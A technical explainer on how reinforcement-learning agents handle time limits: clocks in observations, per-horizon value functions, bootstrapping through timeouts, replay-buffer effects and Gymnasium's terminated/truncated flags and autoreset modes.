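If every episode begins in the same state and nothing is random, an agent that sees the clock can learn a fixed schedule of actions and ignore its surroundings. Pardo and colleagues mention this as an advantage, because such a schedule can be easier to learn than a policy that reacts to the state. But the schedule fails when something pushes the agent off course, so a designer who wants a robust agent still has to vary the starting states.

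### Memory in place of a clock

An agent with memory can sometimes work out the time. A common way to provide memory is to show the agent its last few observations together. This helps if the observations change steadily, but not if the agent has been waiting. In a ten-step Last Moment problem, an agent that sees its last four observations gets "A, A, A, A" on both step 5 and step 10, so it can't tell the two steps apart.

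A recurrent network, which carries information between steps, could in principle count all ten steps. But it would first have to learn to count, and counting wouldn't be enough if the limit changed from one episode to the next. Pardo and colleagues accept that memory may help to an extent, but they consider an explicit clock much simpler. The clock also makes the policy easier to diagnose, because a researcher can hold the state fixed, change the time left, and see how the action changes.

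The clock removes only the state aliasing that time causes. If the agent can't see an obstacle behind a door, knowing the time doesn't reveal it. When part of the state stays hidden like this, the designer can't solve the last step, then the one before it, and so on. Van Zuijlen and Antunes explain that changing the action at an early step changes which hidden states the agent is likely to be in later, and so changes the best later actions too. Their algorithm improves the rule for one time step at a time, sweeping forwards through the episode and then backwards. No change lowers the expected return. The algorithm stops when no change at a single step would help, though changing several steps together might still give a better policy.

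### One value function per horizon

The designer can train a separate value function for each number of steps left, instead of giving one critic the time left as an input. In a small task such as the Two-Goal Gridworld, each value function can be a table.

Separate functions can use data more efficiently. If the rules of the task don't change with time, a single observed move from $s$ to $s'$ is informative about every copy in the stack. The learning rule of De Asis and colleagues exploits this by updating all horizons after every step:

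$$V^h(s) \leftarrow V^h(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V^{h-1}(s') - V^h(s)\,], \qquad h = 1, \dots, H, \qquad V^0 = 0$$

A critic with a clock input normally learns from a move only at the time when it happened, even if the move would have the same effect at other times. Harada did not want to waste this kind of known structure. He also used his explicit treatment of time to model actions of random duration.

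Separate functions also make learning more stable. Ordinary bootstrapping updates a function towards a target computed from that same function. When the function is an approximation and the data come from a different policy, errors can feed back into the target and grow without bound. De Asis and colleagues avoid this feedback because each function's target uses only the function for a shorter horizon, down to $V^0$, which is exactly zero. Once the one-step function settles, the two-step function has a stable target, and so on. This argument assumes that the functions don't share weights. A single network with a clock input shares all of them, so it doesn't get the same protection. De Asis and colleagues also prove convergence for linear approximations, under assumptions that include a fixed policy for collecting the data.

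Computation grows with the number of horizons. A limit of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 value functions, although a computer can update them in parallel. When the agent is only evaluating a fixed policy, it can skip most of them by adding up several observed rewards before it bootstraps. With a horizon of 100 and ten rewards per target, it needs only 10 functions and about 19 operations per step instead of 100. This is harder when the agent is also learning how to act, because the best action can differ at every horizon and the agent needs the skipped functions to know what it would do there.

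De Asis and colleagues propose their method for tasks with and without deadlines. Without a deadline, the agent can choose every action using the longest horizon, always looking, say, ten steps ahead. Under a real deadline, it has to shorten the horizon after every step. In the Last Moment problem, an agent that kept using the longest horizon would never jump, because it would always act as if it had ten steps left.

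A recent method applies the same idea to short deadlines inside a longer task. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy sets a subgoal, such as a position to reach, and a low-level policy chooses the movements. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, let the high-level policy choose a new subgoal every 10 steps and learn a separate value for each number of steps left until that choice. If $g$ is the current subgoal and $g'$ the new one, the basic target is

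$$y = \begin{cases} r + V_{h-1}(s', g) & \text{if } h > 1 \\ r + \gamma V_{10}(s', g') & \text{if } h = 1 \end{cases}$$

When the ten steps run out, the agent can still earn reward under the new subgoal, so the count resets to 10 and the target still includes the value of later steps. That value is set to zero only when the episode actually ends. Without the count, the critic couldn't distinguish a step that continues the old subgoal from one that leads to a new choice.

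Liu and Jing tested the full method on AntFall, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to move around and handle an object. After 10 million steps, the method succeeded in 32.8% of evaluations, compared with 9.6% for HIRO, an earlier hierarchical method. Across five paired runs, the average gain was 23.2 percentage points (95% interval: 8.8 to 39.2). On a related pushing task, the method reached 14.0% and HIRO 0.0%, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

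The gain can't be attributed to the clock alone, because the method also changes how the critic combines rewards and estimates, and none of the team's ablations removed the remaining time. On AntFall, removing a single correction to the next step's value lowered success by 32.8 percentage points.

### Random endings that need no clock

Some deadlines strike at random. Suppose that after every step the episode ends with the same probability $p$, whatever the agent has done and however long it has been running. The agent then receives the next state's value with probability $1-p$ and nothing with probability $p$:

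$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,r + \gamma\,((1-p)\,V(s') + p \times 0)\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,r + \gamma(1-p)\,V(s')\,]$$

This is the equation for an endless task with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-p)$. A clock would add nothing, because an agent that has survived 500 steps has the same expected number of steps left as one that has just started.

In a Last Moment problem with this kind of ending, the best action never changes. After a jump, the agent spends an average of $(1-p)/p$ steps in the trap, so the expected return from jumping is $1-(1-p)/p$ without discounting. If $p$ is 0.1, the return is −8, and the agent should always wait. Jumping is better than waiting only if $p$ is above one half, and then the agent should jump immediately.

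The equivalence also works in the other direction. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, include a proof that an endless task with discount factor $\gamma$ has the same expected return as an undiscounted task that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. They stress that the two are equal only in expectation. The standing hopper has a discounted return of exactly 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If its episodes instead have a 1% chance of ending after each step, the undiscounted return averages 100, but its standard deviation is also about 100. An agent learning from such episodes would need many of them to estimate the average well.

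A critic that doesn't get the time left as an input wrongly treats a fixed deadline as random in this way. The extra factors of 0.999 for the standing hopper and two thirds in the Two-Goal Gridworld would be right if the endings were random, but the probability of ending is zero until the last step and one at that step.

An agent can still need a clock when the time limit is random, if the chance of the episode ending changes over time. Suppose the designer draws the limit evenly from 50 to 100 steps. The episode can't end before step 50, and the longer it runs after that, the more likely it is to end at the next step. The agent should then see at least the elapsed time. It doesn't need a clock if the chance of ending depends only on the current state and action, and it can observe the relevant parts of that state. For example, if a car is more likely to crash on a wet bend, the agent must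 be able to see the bend and the water.

In tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or fails, episode length depends on the policy. One standard way of computing policy updates averages over the states the agent visits. Ribera Borrell and colleagues show that the correct formula multiplies this average by the expected episode length. Many algorithms leave this factor out, so the effective size of their updates changes as the agent learns to survive longer or finish sooner. In most of the paper's experiments, the corrected formulas outperformed the usual ones, mainly by speeding up learning.

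### Why a hidden clock often does little harm

Many agents without a clock still perform well, and Pardo and colleagues give several possible reasons. One is that the limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games for testing agents, has a five-minute limit, and many episodes end before that.

The observations may also contain clues to the time. A runner that sees how far it has come can estimate how long it has been running, but as the policy improves and the runner gets faster, the same distance corresponds to an earlier time. In other tasks, the agent rarely meets the same state at different times. A robot assembling a cabinet, for example, sees a nearly finished cabinet only near the end of an episode, so the critic seldom has to average an early value with a late one.

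Wrong values can also leave the choice of action unchanged, as Pardo and colleagues mentioned in the workshop version. If the hidden clock lowers the estimated value of every action in a state by 10 points, the best action still has the highest value. The choice can change when the clock affects some actions more than others. In the Two-Goal Gridworld, the hidden clock reduced the value of the distant goal far more than that of the near one.

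The discount factor also determines how much of an episode the deadline affects. If an agent earns a steady reward, the true value stays within 1% of what it would be with no deadline until 44 steps before the end when $\gamma$ is 0.9, or until 459 steps before the end when $\gamma$ is 0.99. When $\gamma$ is 0.999, the deadline changes the value by more than 1% throughout a 1,000-step episode. A designer can therefore make a hidden clock almost harmless by discounting strongly, but the agent will then give little weight to rewards more than a few dozen steps away, even when it has time to earn them.

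## When the limit exists only for training: bootstrapping through it

If a time limit exists only to organise training, the learning rule should keep bootstrapping through it. Pardo and colleagues call this *partial-episode bootstrapping* and tested it on simulated robots that had to keep going thousands of times longer than their training episodes.

### From the endless return to a one-step target

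If the software stops an episode after step $T$, the endless return from an earlier step is still $G_t = G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t} G_T$. The agent can't observe $G_T$, because the software resets the environment first, but it can estimate its average. If the agent would have kept following the same policy $\pi$, and the last state $S_T$ contains everything that matters for the future, then the expected value of $G_T$ is $v_\pi(S_T)$. Averaging both sides gives

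$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\, v_\pi(S_T) \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The total doesn't depend on where the episode is cut off. For the standing hopper with $\gamma = 0.99$, the value at the start of a 50-step episode is 39.5 from observed rewards plus $0.605 \times 100 = 60.5$ from the value of the last state. In a 300-step episode, the two parts are 95.1 and 4.9, which also add up to 100.

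Setting $T = t+1$ in the equation and replacing the true value with the critic's estimate $V$ gives the one-step target for a truncation, $y = r + \gamma V(s')$, which is the same as on any ordinary step. Methods that add up several rewards before they bootstrap need the same correction at the truncation, though their code is more complicated.

The critic's estimate for the last state is wrong at first, but it improves with repetition. Suppose the critic starts at 0 for the standing hopper. The first target is 1. Once the estimate reaches 1, the target becomes 1.99, then 2.97, and so on. After $n$ such replacements the estimate is $100\,(1 - 0.99^n)$, which is within 1 of the true value of 100 when $n$ reaches 459. Each replacement adds one more step of future reward, so the critic can learn the value of an endless future even though no training episode lasts longer than 50 steps.

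### Why short episodes do the most damage

The standing hopper is in effect a task with one state and a reward of 1 per step. If the clock is hidden and timeouts count as ends, the earlier calculation of its value extends to any episode length $T$:

$$V = 1 + \gamma\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{T}\right)V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{T}\right)}$$

This gives the 91 calculated earlier for $T = 1{,}000$, but only 34 for $T = 50$. The table compares this value with the Monte Carlo estimate, which averages the returns the agent observed before each cut. The true value is 100 in every row.

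| Steps per episode | One-step estimate, cuts treated as ends | Average observed return |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.6 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 37.2 |
| 300 | 75.2 | 68.6 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 90.1 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The size of the error depends on how the episode length compares with $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter to the discounted return. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 100 steps, and episodes of that length give an estimate of about half the true value. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the true value is 1,000, and even 1,000-step episodes give an estimate of about 500.

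This kind of error makes the agent short-sighted. Suppose the hopper could also make a leap that earns 50 points and ends in a fall. Standing is worth 100, so it should never leap. If episodes are cut off at 50 steps and the cutoff is treated as a true ending, the agent estimates that standing is worth 34 and leaps at once. With 1,000-step episodes, the estimate is 91, which is still too low, but the agent correctly keeps standing.

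A large experiment at Google fits this pattern. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, including the Hopper, to compare over 50 design choices, including whether to treat timeouts differently from true terminations. Doing so made no visible difference to the scores, which they attribute to the 1,000-step limits. They recommend no special handling of timeouts when the limit is that long.

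Their special treatment was a variant of bootstrapping. For the last state in which the agent acted, they used the critic's current estimate as its own target and skipped the policy update. In the one-state task, the estimate also settles at 100 with this variant, because the last step no longer pulls it down. The variant is therefore unlikely to explain why they found no difference. But they scored the agents on episodes of ordinary length, so we can't tell from the experiment whether bootstrapping would have helped the robots keep going after step 1,000.

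### Trained for seconds, evaluated for hours

Pardo and colleagues tested this. They trained PPO agents on the Hopper and Walker2d in episodes of at most 300 steps, or 2.4 simulated seconds (the paper's introduction gives 200 steps for the Hopper). Evaluation episodes ended only when the robot fell or after a million steps, which is more than two hours of simulated time. One group of agents bootstrapped through the timeouts and another treated them as ends. A third group also treated them as ends but trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps, to check whether longer episodes alone would solve the problem. The discount factor was 0.99, and each group used the same 10 random seeds.

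The bootstrapping agents clearly outperformed ordinary PPO on both robots. On the Hopper, one bootstrapping agent hopped for the full million steps, and Pardo and colleagues published a video showing more than two hours of the hopping. An agent trained for a real 300-step deadline would be unsuited to this task, because the best way to finish a 300-step episode is to throw itself forward and fall.

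The learning curves are weaker evidence of endurance than the million-step limit suggests, because they show the discounted sum of rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, steps after 1,000 carry less than 0.01% of the total weight, so a robot that falls at step 1,000 would score almost the same as one that hops for two hours. The evidence for two hours of hopping comes from the reported run itself. The curves do show that bootstrapping improved movement over the first few hundred steps, including some beyond the 300-step training limit.

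The cube-pushing task gives a more direct measure because the score is the number of targets the cube reaches in the 1,000-step evaluation. The agent controls a ball that rolls on a walled floor and pushes the cube. It observes the positions of the ball, cube and target, the velocities of the ball and cube, and the cube's rotation. The walls stop the cube slightly before they stop the ball, so the ball can get behind the cube and free it from a corner.

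The agent earns no reward for getting closer to the target, so an untrained agent could wander for a long time without learning anything. The 50-step training limit restarts it often, but the reward for a second target usually comes after the cutoff. In the one-state calculation, treating each cutoff as a true end of the episode has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.97. A target 50 steps away then counts for 22% of its reward instead of 61%, so the agent has much less reason to prepare for it.

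Bootstrapping agents reached far more targets than ordinary PPO. Pardo and colleagues tuned the amount of random exploration and found that the same setting worked best for both kinds of agent, so a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Old experience that goes out of date

Experience replay adds another problem, because a stored timeout can mislead the agent long after the episode in which it happened. *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (Zhang and Sutton, 2017) reported that large replay buffers can badly slow learning. One of its tests was a grid maze with a fixed start and goal. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, and it stays where it is if it walks into a wall. It keeps a table of values, all initially 0, and takes a random action 10% of the time.

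Pardo and colleagues repeated the test with a limit of 200 steps and 30 random seeds. When they treated timeouts as ends, they got the same result as the original, with performance deteriorating quickly as the buffer grew. When they bootstrapped through the timeouts, the agent learned much faster and the size of the buffer had almost no effect. (The text of their paper describes the test as undiscounted, while the caption of the results gives a discount factor of 0.99.)

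Their explanation is the one that applied to the Last Moment problem: timeouts happen in different places as the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose the best route from some cell takes 30 steps, so without discounting the cell is worth −30. Early in training, the agent walks into the wall beside this cell 20 times, and on one of those occasions the time runs out. If the buffer records the timeout as an end, bumping into the wall appears to have a 1 in 20 chance of finishing the task. The estimated value of doing it over and over is

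$$V = -1 + \tfrac{19}{20}V = -20$$

which looks better than walking to the goal. An agent that really did this for whole episodes would run out of time only once in 200 steps, and the same calculation would give −200. The stored sample exaggerates the chance because it comes from a period when the agent behaved differently.

A buffer that holds 100 steps discards the misleading record within 100 steps. A buffer of 100,000 keeps it for 100,000 steps, and the agent also takes longer to learn from new experience that contradicts it. Zhang and Sutton give the probability that an agent replays a new step within $k$ steps if it draws one sample at a time from a full buffer of size $m$:

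$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{m}\right)^k$$

For $k = 100$ this is 63% with a buffer of 100 and 0.1% with a buffer of 100,000. Bootstrapping removes the false ending, so the stored step records only that the agent hit the wall, lost a point and stayed in the same cell, which remains true however the policy changes.

In a later revision of their paper, Zhang and Sutton thanked members of Pardo's team for pointing out the timeout error. They adopted partial-episode bootstrapping and raised the maze's limit to 5,000 steps to make timeouts rare. Even with these changes, learning with a table of values became steadily slower as the buffer grew from 100 to 100,000 steps. With a small neural network, agents with buffers of 100,000 or a million steps failed to find the best route, although a buffer of only 100 was also too small for the network to learn anything.

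The two teams' maze results don't match exactly, but the comparison is imperfect because they used different time limits and one team measured progress by training steps, the other by episodes. The timeout error seems to explain most of the damage in the original maze test, but the delay before the agent replays new experience is a separate problem. Zhang and Sutton reduced this delay by adding the newest step to every batch, which helped in the maze and on Lunar Lander but not much in the video game Pong.

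The warning about buffer size has had little effect on common practice. According to *Endpoint Replay* (2026), popular algorithms still typically use a buffer of a million steps, and researchers almost always prefer large buffers for performance, although some studies have found benefits in small ones.

### When the last state's value is a guess

Partial-episode bootstrapping depends on the critic's value estimate for the last state. If that estimate is too high by $\varepsilon$, the error in the value of a state $T-t$ steps earlier is $\gamma^{T-t}\varepsilon$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first state of a 50-step episode receives 61% of the error, the first state of a 300-step episode 5%, and the first state of a 1,000-step episode almost nothing. The method is therefore more useful when episodes are short, but also more dependent on a good critic.

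The critic learns a state's value from what happens after the agent acts there, so it can only guess the value of states unlike any the agent has acted in. This is rarely a problem in the Hopper, because the pose at step 300 resembles poses from the middle of earlier hops, and the observations leave out the distance covered. But in a large maze where every episode starts at the entrance and lasts 50 steps, the agent can reach a cell 50 moves away and never act from it. The critic's estimate for that cell stays a guess, and bootstrapping passes the guess into the estimates for cells nearer the entrance.

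Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can ruin learning. They studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Such an agent first trains a model of the environment on them, then practises in short simulated runs that start from recorded states. The runs are short because the model's errors build up. At the end of each run, the agent bootstraps from the last state.

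When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true environment, performance collapsed on many tasks, even though researchers had blamed the remaining problems on inaccurate models. On one Hopper dataset, the normalised score of a leading method fell from 112.6 to 6.1, and on one Walker2d dataset it fell from 87.7 to 7.2. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, was much less affected, and on one of its three datasets the score hardly changed.

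They traced the cause to states that the agent could reach only on the last step of a run. The critic used its value estimates for these states in targets but never corrected those estimates. Because the policy prefers actions with high estimated values, it moved towards whichever of these states the critic overestimated most. This raised the targets further, and the estimates grew without bound.

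A simpler test isolated the problem. A point moved around a plane in runs of 10 steps, although the full task lasted 30. The agent improved for the first 25 rounds of training but later ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary spot at the edge of its range. When Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values for the states at the edge, only 0.4% of those the agent encountered, it learned the task.

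Treating every cutoff as a true ending would have kept these guesses out of the targets, but it would have caused the short-sightedness described above. The team instead trains several critics and bootstraps from the lowest estimate. The critics tend to disagree about states they have never learned from, so the lowest estimate is cautious. With the true environment, this raised the score on the same Hopper data to 107.2.

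Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states to give the critic the experience it lacks. If some episodes in the maze begin 50 moves from the entrance, the agent can learn the value of those cells, and the estimates spread back to the entrance. Pardo and colleagues also suggest ending episodes early on purpose in training schemes that start the agent near the goal and gradually move the starting point farther away. Once the agent reaches states it has already learned well, the software can stop the episode and bootstrap from there.

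### Running past the nominal limit

Monte Carlo methods don't bootstrap from a value estimate, so when a time limit cuts an episode short, the returns they learn from leave out all later rewards. This is why the standing hopper's average observed return in 50-step episodes is even lower than the one-step estimate, which includes the critic's value for the next state on the first 49 steps.

The alternative to bootstrapping is to run episodes for $k$ steps beyond the nominal limit, as *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* does to train a critic before reinforcement learning begins. The agent first imitates an expert, then acts in the environment to collect returns, and the critic learns to predict those returns. This method avoids bootstrapping because the critic starts with random weights and at first has no useful estimates to bootstrap from.

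To keep the earlier bound on the missing tail, $r_{\max}\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$, within a tolerance $\tau$, the designer needs

$$k \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\big)}{\ln \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, a tolerance of 1 requires 459 extra steps, and a tolerance of 10 requires 230. A hopper that moves at 2 metres per second earns about 3 points per step instead of 1, so a tolerance of 1 then requires 568 extra steps.

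The bound also covers every earlier step, because discounting shrinks the missing part further. It doesn't cover returns that begin during the extra steps, because fewer steps remain before the final cut. The extra steps serve mainly to complete the returns of the steps before them. Adding 459 steps makes a 1,000-step episode 46% longer and a 50-step episode ten times as long.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* reports that, despite the extra steps, the extended limit reduced the number of environment steps needed to reach a target score by an average of 10.4% across 15 simulated robot tasks. This result is for one pretraining method, and the main training phase still used PPO, which bootstraps.

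A designer can also combine the two approaches by running the agent $k$ steps past the limit and then bootstrapping, which multiplies any error in the critic's estimate by $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 69 extra steps halve the error. This is useful when the critic is poor but running hundreds of extra steps is impractical.

### Discounting each transition separately

A year before Pardo and colleagues released their work, White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more general way to represent endings. The discount factor becomes a function $\gamma(s,a,s')$ of the state, the action and the next state, and the return multiplies the factors along the way:

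$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1} R_{t+2} + \gamma_{t+1}\gamma_{t+2} R_{t+3} + \dots, \qquad \gamma_{t+1} = \gamma(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1})$$

An episode ends wherever the discount factor is 0. The agent needs no special final state and moves from the end of one episode to the start of the next. White illustrates this with a chain of three states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. Every step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the agent moves right from $s_3$, which takes it back to $s_1$. The discount factor is 0 on that move and 1 on all others. If the agent always moves right, the states have values of −3, −2 and −1, as in an ordinary episodic task.

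A time limit doesn't fit this scheme as easily. Suppose the software resets the agent to $s_1$ after two steps, when it has just moved from $s_2$ to $s_3$. Assume other episodes start in $s_3$, so the critic has learned its value.

| Treatment of the timeout | Target for the move from $s_2$ |
|---|---|
| As an ending, with a factor of 0 | −1 |
| As an ordinary move to $s_1$, with a factor of 1 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
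| Partial-episode bootstrapping from $s_3$ | −1 − 1 = −2 |

Only the last target is right. The factor of 0 ignores the step that remains, while treating the reset as a move makes it look as if the agent's last action sent it back to the start. The second mistake can also overstate the value of that action. If a hopper is about to fall when the time runs out, the reset puts it safely upright, and the critic would credit the last action with a recovery that the agent could never make.

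According to Pardo and colleagues, an agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping never experiences the reset as a transition, and the discount factor stays constant, so the agent can learn values for an open-ended task from short pieces of it. Of the two methods, they consider this one better suited to tasks such as the Hopper, which have no natural division into episodes.

White's approach is more useful when a boundary has a meaning in the task. The factor can lie between 0 and 1, so the agent gives partial weight to what follows the boundary. White demonstrates this with a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The taxi loses 1 point for each step and a little more for a turn, and the extra penalty for turning doubles once the passenger is on board.

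With a factor of 0 at the pickup, the taxi took the route with the fewest turns to the passenger, but then had to make more of the penalized turns afterwards and scored −8 in total. With a factor of 0.1, it approached the passenger from a better direction and scored −7.7, the best possible result. The gain is small, but the taxi went wrong for the same reason that a badly handled timeout causes errors. The factor of 0 left everything after the pickup out of the route's value.

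## Implementing the distinction and testing that it works

To handle a time limit correctly, the learning rule must take into account why an episode stopped and which state it stopped in. Training software can lose either piece of information without crashing, and the agent often still learns something, so the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

### From one flag to two

A training program advances the environment by calling `step`. Before Gym 0.26, this function returned an observation, a reward, a `done` flag and an `info` dictionary of extra information. The flag meant only that the environment needed a reset. If a time limit had caused the stop, an entry in `info` recorded this, but the Farama Foundation found that many programs ignored the entry.

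On 21 July 2022 the foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial". (DQN, or deep Q-network, is a widely taught algorithm that learns $Q$ with a neural network.) Only the tutorial for TensorFlow Agents, a Google library, handled timeouts correctly. Google had noticed the problem and written its own `step` function, which returns a discount factor instead of `done`. A discount factor of 0 marks a true end.

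Gym 0.26 and all versions of Gymnasium return two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`, in place of `done`. The developers considered returning a discount factor, as Google does, replacing `done` with an integer that encodes the four combinations of the two flags, or giving `done` a custom boolean type that also records the cause. They rejected these options mainly because old programs would have kept running with the old mistake, without prompting anyone to fix them. With the new interface, a program that expects four return values gets five and stops with an error. The developers also objected that a discount factor belongs to the learning method, while Gym is meant to describe only environments.

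The error doesn't guarantee a correct repair, however. Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* offers `done = terminated or truncated` as a simple fix that works in many cases. This line is fine for deciding when to reset the environment. But if the program goes on to use `done` in its targets, timeouts count as true ends again. The target needs `terminated` alone:

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{terminated})\,V(s')$$

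In current versions, a wrapper called `TimeLimit` counts the steps. According to Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.common*, it sets `truncated` to true when the count reaches the limit and leaves `terminated` unchanged. Both flags are therefore true if the Hopper falls on step 1,000. The formula above handles this case correctly, but a program that checks `truncated` first and bootstraps if it is true would wrongly add estimated future rewards, even though the fall ended the episode.

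The wrapper also can't implement a real deadline, because it never sets `terminated`. If the deadline is part of the task, the environment itself has to set `terminated` on the last step. Gymnasium has a separate wrapper that adds the current step to the observation, but the designer still has to set the right flag.

### Two masks in one calculation

PPO and similar algorithms need an *advantage* for each action, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. The one-step difference $y - V(s)$ is one such estimate, but it relies heavily on the critic. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) also adds the differences from later steps, with shrinking weights:

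$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,(1 - e_t)\,V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,(1 - d_t)\,A_{t+1}$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the task terminated at this step, and $d_t$ is 1 if the episode stopped for any reason. The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the advantage is the one-step difference, and at 1 it uses all the rewards the agent observed. The program works backwards from the last step.

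The factor $1 - e_t$ removes the next state's value after a termination. The factor $1 - d_t$ stops the backward sum whenever an episode ends, including at a timeout, because the next row of stored data belongs to a different episode. The two factors need separate flags because $e_t$ is 0 and $d_t$ is 1 at a timeout.

In the open-ended task, the standing hopper earns a reward of 1 per step, and a correct critic gives every state a value of 100. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every difference is $1 + 99 - 100 = 0$, so every advantage is also 0. If the program uses `done` in both places, the difference at a timeout is $1 - 100 = -99$. Each step further back multiplies this error by $\gamma\lambda$, which is 0.9405 for $\lambda = 0.95$.

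| Steps before the timeout | Advantage with separate flags | Advantage with `done` in both places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −99.0 |
| 10 | 0 | −53.6 |
| 20 | 0 | −29.0 |
| 50 | 0 | −4.6 |

The error stays above 1 point for the last 75 steps of the episode, and the policy update discourages every action taken in those steps. The error also affects the critic, which PPO implementations usually train towards $A_t + V(S_t)$. Twenty steps before the timeout, this target is 71 instead of 100.

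Using `terminated` in both places causes a different mistake, because the backward sum then carries advantage from the next episode back across the timeout. If the first action of that episode has an advantage of 30, the last action before the timeout receives about 28 points of credit for an action taken after the reset.

The GAE function in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library takes separate `done` and `terminated` flags, but it uses `done` for both if the caller omits `terminated`. It then treats reaching a time limit as a termination, which produces the −99.

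If a batch ends while the robot is still hopping, the value of the next state belongs in the last difference $\delta$, and the backward sum should start from 0. According to *rl-triton*, starting the sum from the next state's value counts that value twice. In the example, this would give the last action a spurious advantage of $0.9405 \times 100 \approx 94$.

The mistake is tempting because a closely related calculation does start from that value. The $\lambda$-return, a target for the critic that mixes observed rewards with value estimates, splits the discounted next value into two parts. At the edge of the batch it equals

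$$1 + 0.99 \times 0.05 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 0.95 \times 100 = 1 + 4.95 + 94.05 = 100$$

The value 94.05 is correct here but wrong in GAE. Both results look plausible, so a test that checks only for infinite or undefined numbers would miss the error. *rl-triton* therefore compares each of its fast routines with an independent step-by-step calculation.

### The state that the reset overwrites

Even with the right flags, a program can evaluate the wrong state. A *vectorised environment* runs many copies of an environment side by side. Their episodes end at different times, so the software resets each copy automatically instead of waiting for the others. The observation returned at the end of an episode may then be the first observation of the next one.

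Suppose the hopper's last state is worth 100, but the starting state is worth only 60 because the robot still has to find its balance. If the program bootstraps from the starting state, the difference at the timeout is

$$\delta = 1 + 0.99 \times 60 - 100 = -39.6$$

This error also spreads to earlier steps and is −11.6 twenty steps back. The error can also be positive. If the robot is toppling when time runs out and its last state is worth 20, using the starting state's value instead makes the target 39.6 points too high.

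The program therefore needs the *final observation*, the one from just before the reset. Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* describes three ways Gymnasium can handle the reset. Gymnasium's built-in vectorised environments have supported all three since version 1.1.

| Reset mode | Observation returned when an episode ends | What the training program has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step (default) | The final observation | Leave the following reset step out of the data |
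| Same-step | The first observation of the new episode | Take the final observation from `info["final_obs"]` |
| Disabled | The final observation | Reset the finished copies itself |

Next-step mode puts the final observation where the program reads it, but adds a step that isn't part of any episode. On the call after an ending, the environment ignores the agent's action, resets itself and returns the starting observation with a reward of 0 and both flags false. In the stored data, this looks like an ordinary step from the end of one episode to the start of the next. Training on it gives the last state a target of $0 + 0.99 \times 60 = 59.4$ instead of 100. After a fall, it also trains the critic to value the state of a robot lying on the ground at 59.4. Masking the reset step, so that neither the critic nor the policy learns from it, avoids both errors.

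Older versions of Gymnasium's automatic-reset wrapper returned the first observation of the new episode and stored the last observation of the old one in `info` as `final_observation`. Version 1.0 switched the wrapper to next-step resets and removed that entry, and version 1.5 added same-step resets, which use the name `final_obs`. Code that applies its timeout correction only when it finds `final_observation` will silently skip the correction in newer versions.

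The autoreset mode varies between libraries. ManiSkill, a robot simulation package, fixes it to same-step in *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium*. A training program should therefore read `autoreset_mode` from the environment's metadata when it starts, and stop if it doesn't support that mode. Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.vector.vector_env* names this entry and warns that some training algorithms work only with particular modes.

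Storing the final observation separately creates another source of bugs, because every step that processes ordinary observations must also process this one. The *Changelog* (2026) of Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of learning algorithms, lists several such bugs. One component rescaled every observation except the final one, another failed to reorder the final observation's image channels, and a third built it incorrectly when stacking frames. In each case, the critic received an input in the wrong form when estimating the value needed for bootstrapping.

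Experience replay can also lose the final observation. Stable-Baselines3 has a memory-saving option that doesn't store each next observation separately. Because of a bug, the library has not allowed this option to be used with timeout handling since version 1.6.

Vectorised environments in Gym before version 0.22 didn't return the final observation. It can't be recovered, so PyTorch's library fills the gap with NaN ("not a number") values. This is safer than silently using the starting observation, because NaN spreads through the calculation and makes the problem visible. The program has to skip these entries rather than mask them by multiplying by zero, since zero times NaN is still NaN.

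### Adding the missing value to the reward

If the advantage code accepts only a single `done` flag, the program can correct the reward instead. At a timeout, it replaces $r$ with $r + \gamma V(s')$ and then treats the step as the end of the episode. In the example, the reward becomes 100 and the difference is $100 + 0 - 100 = 0$, as it should be.

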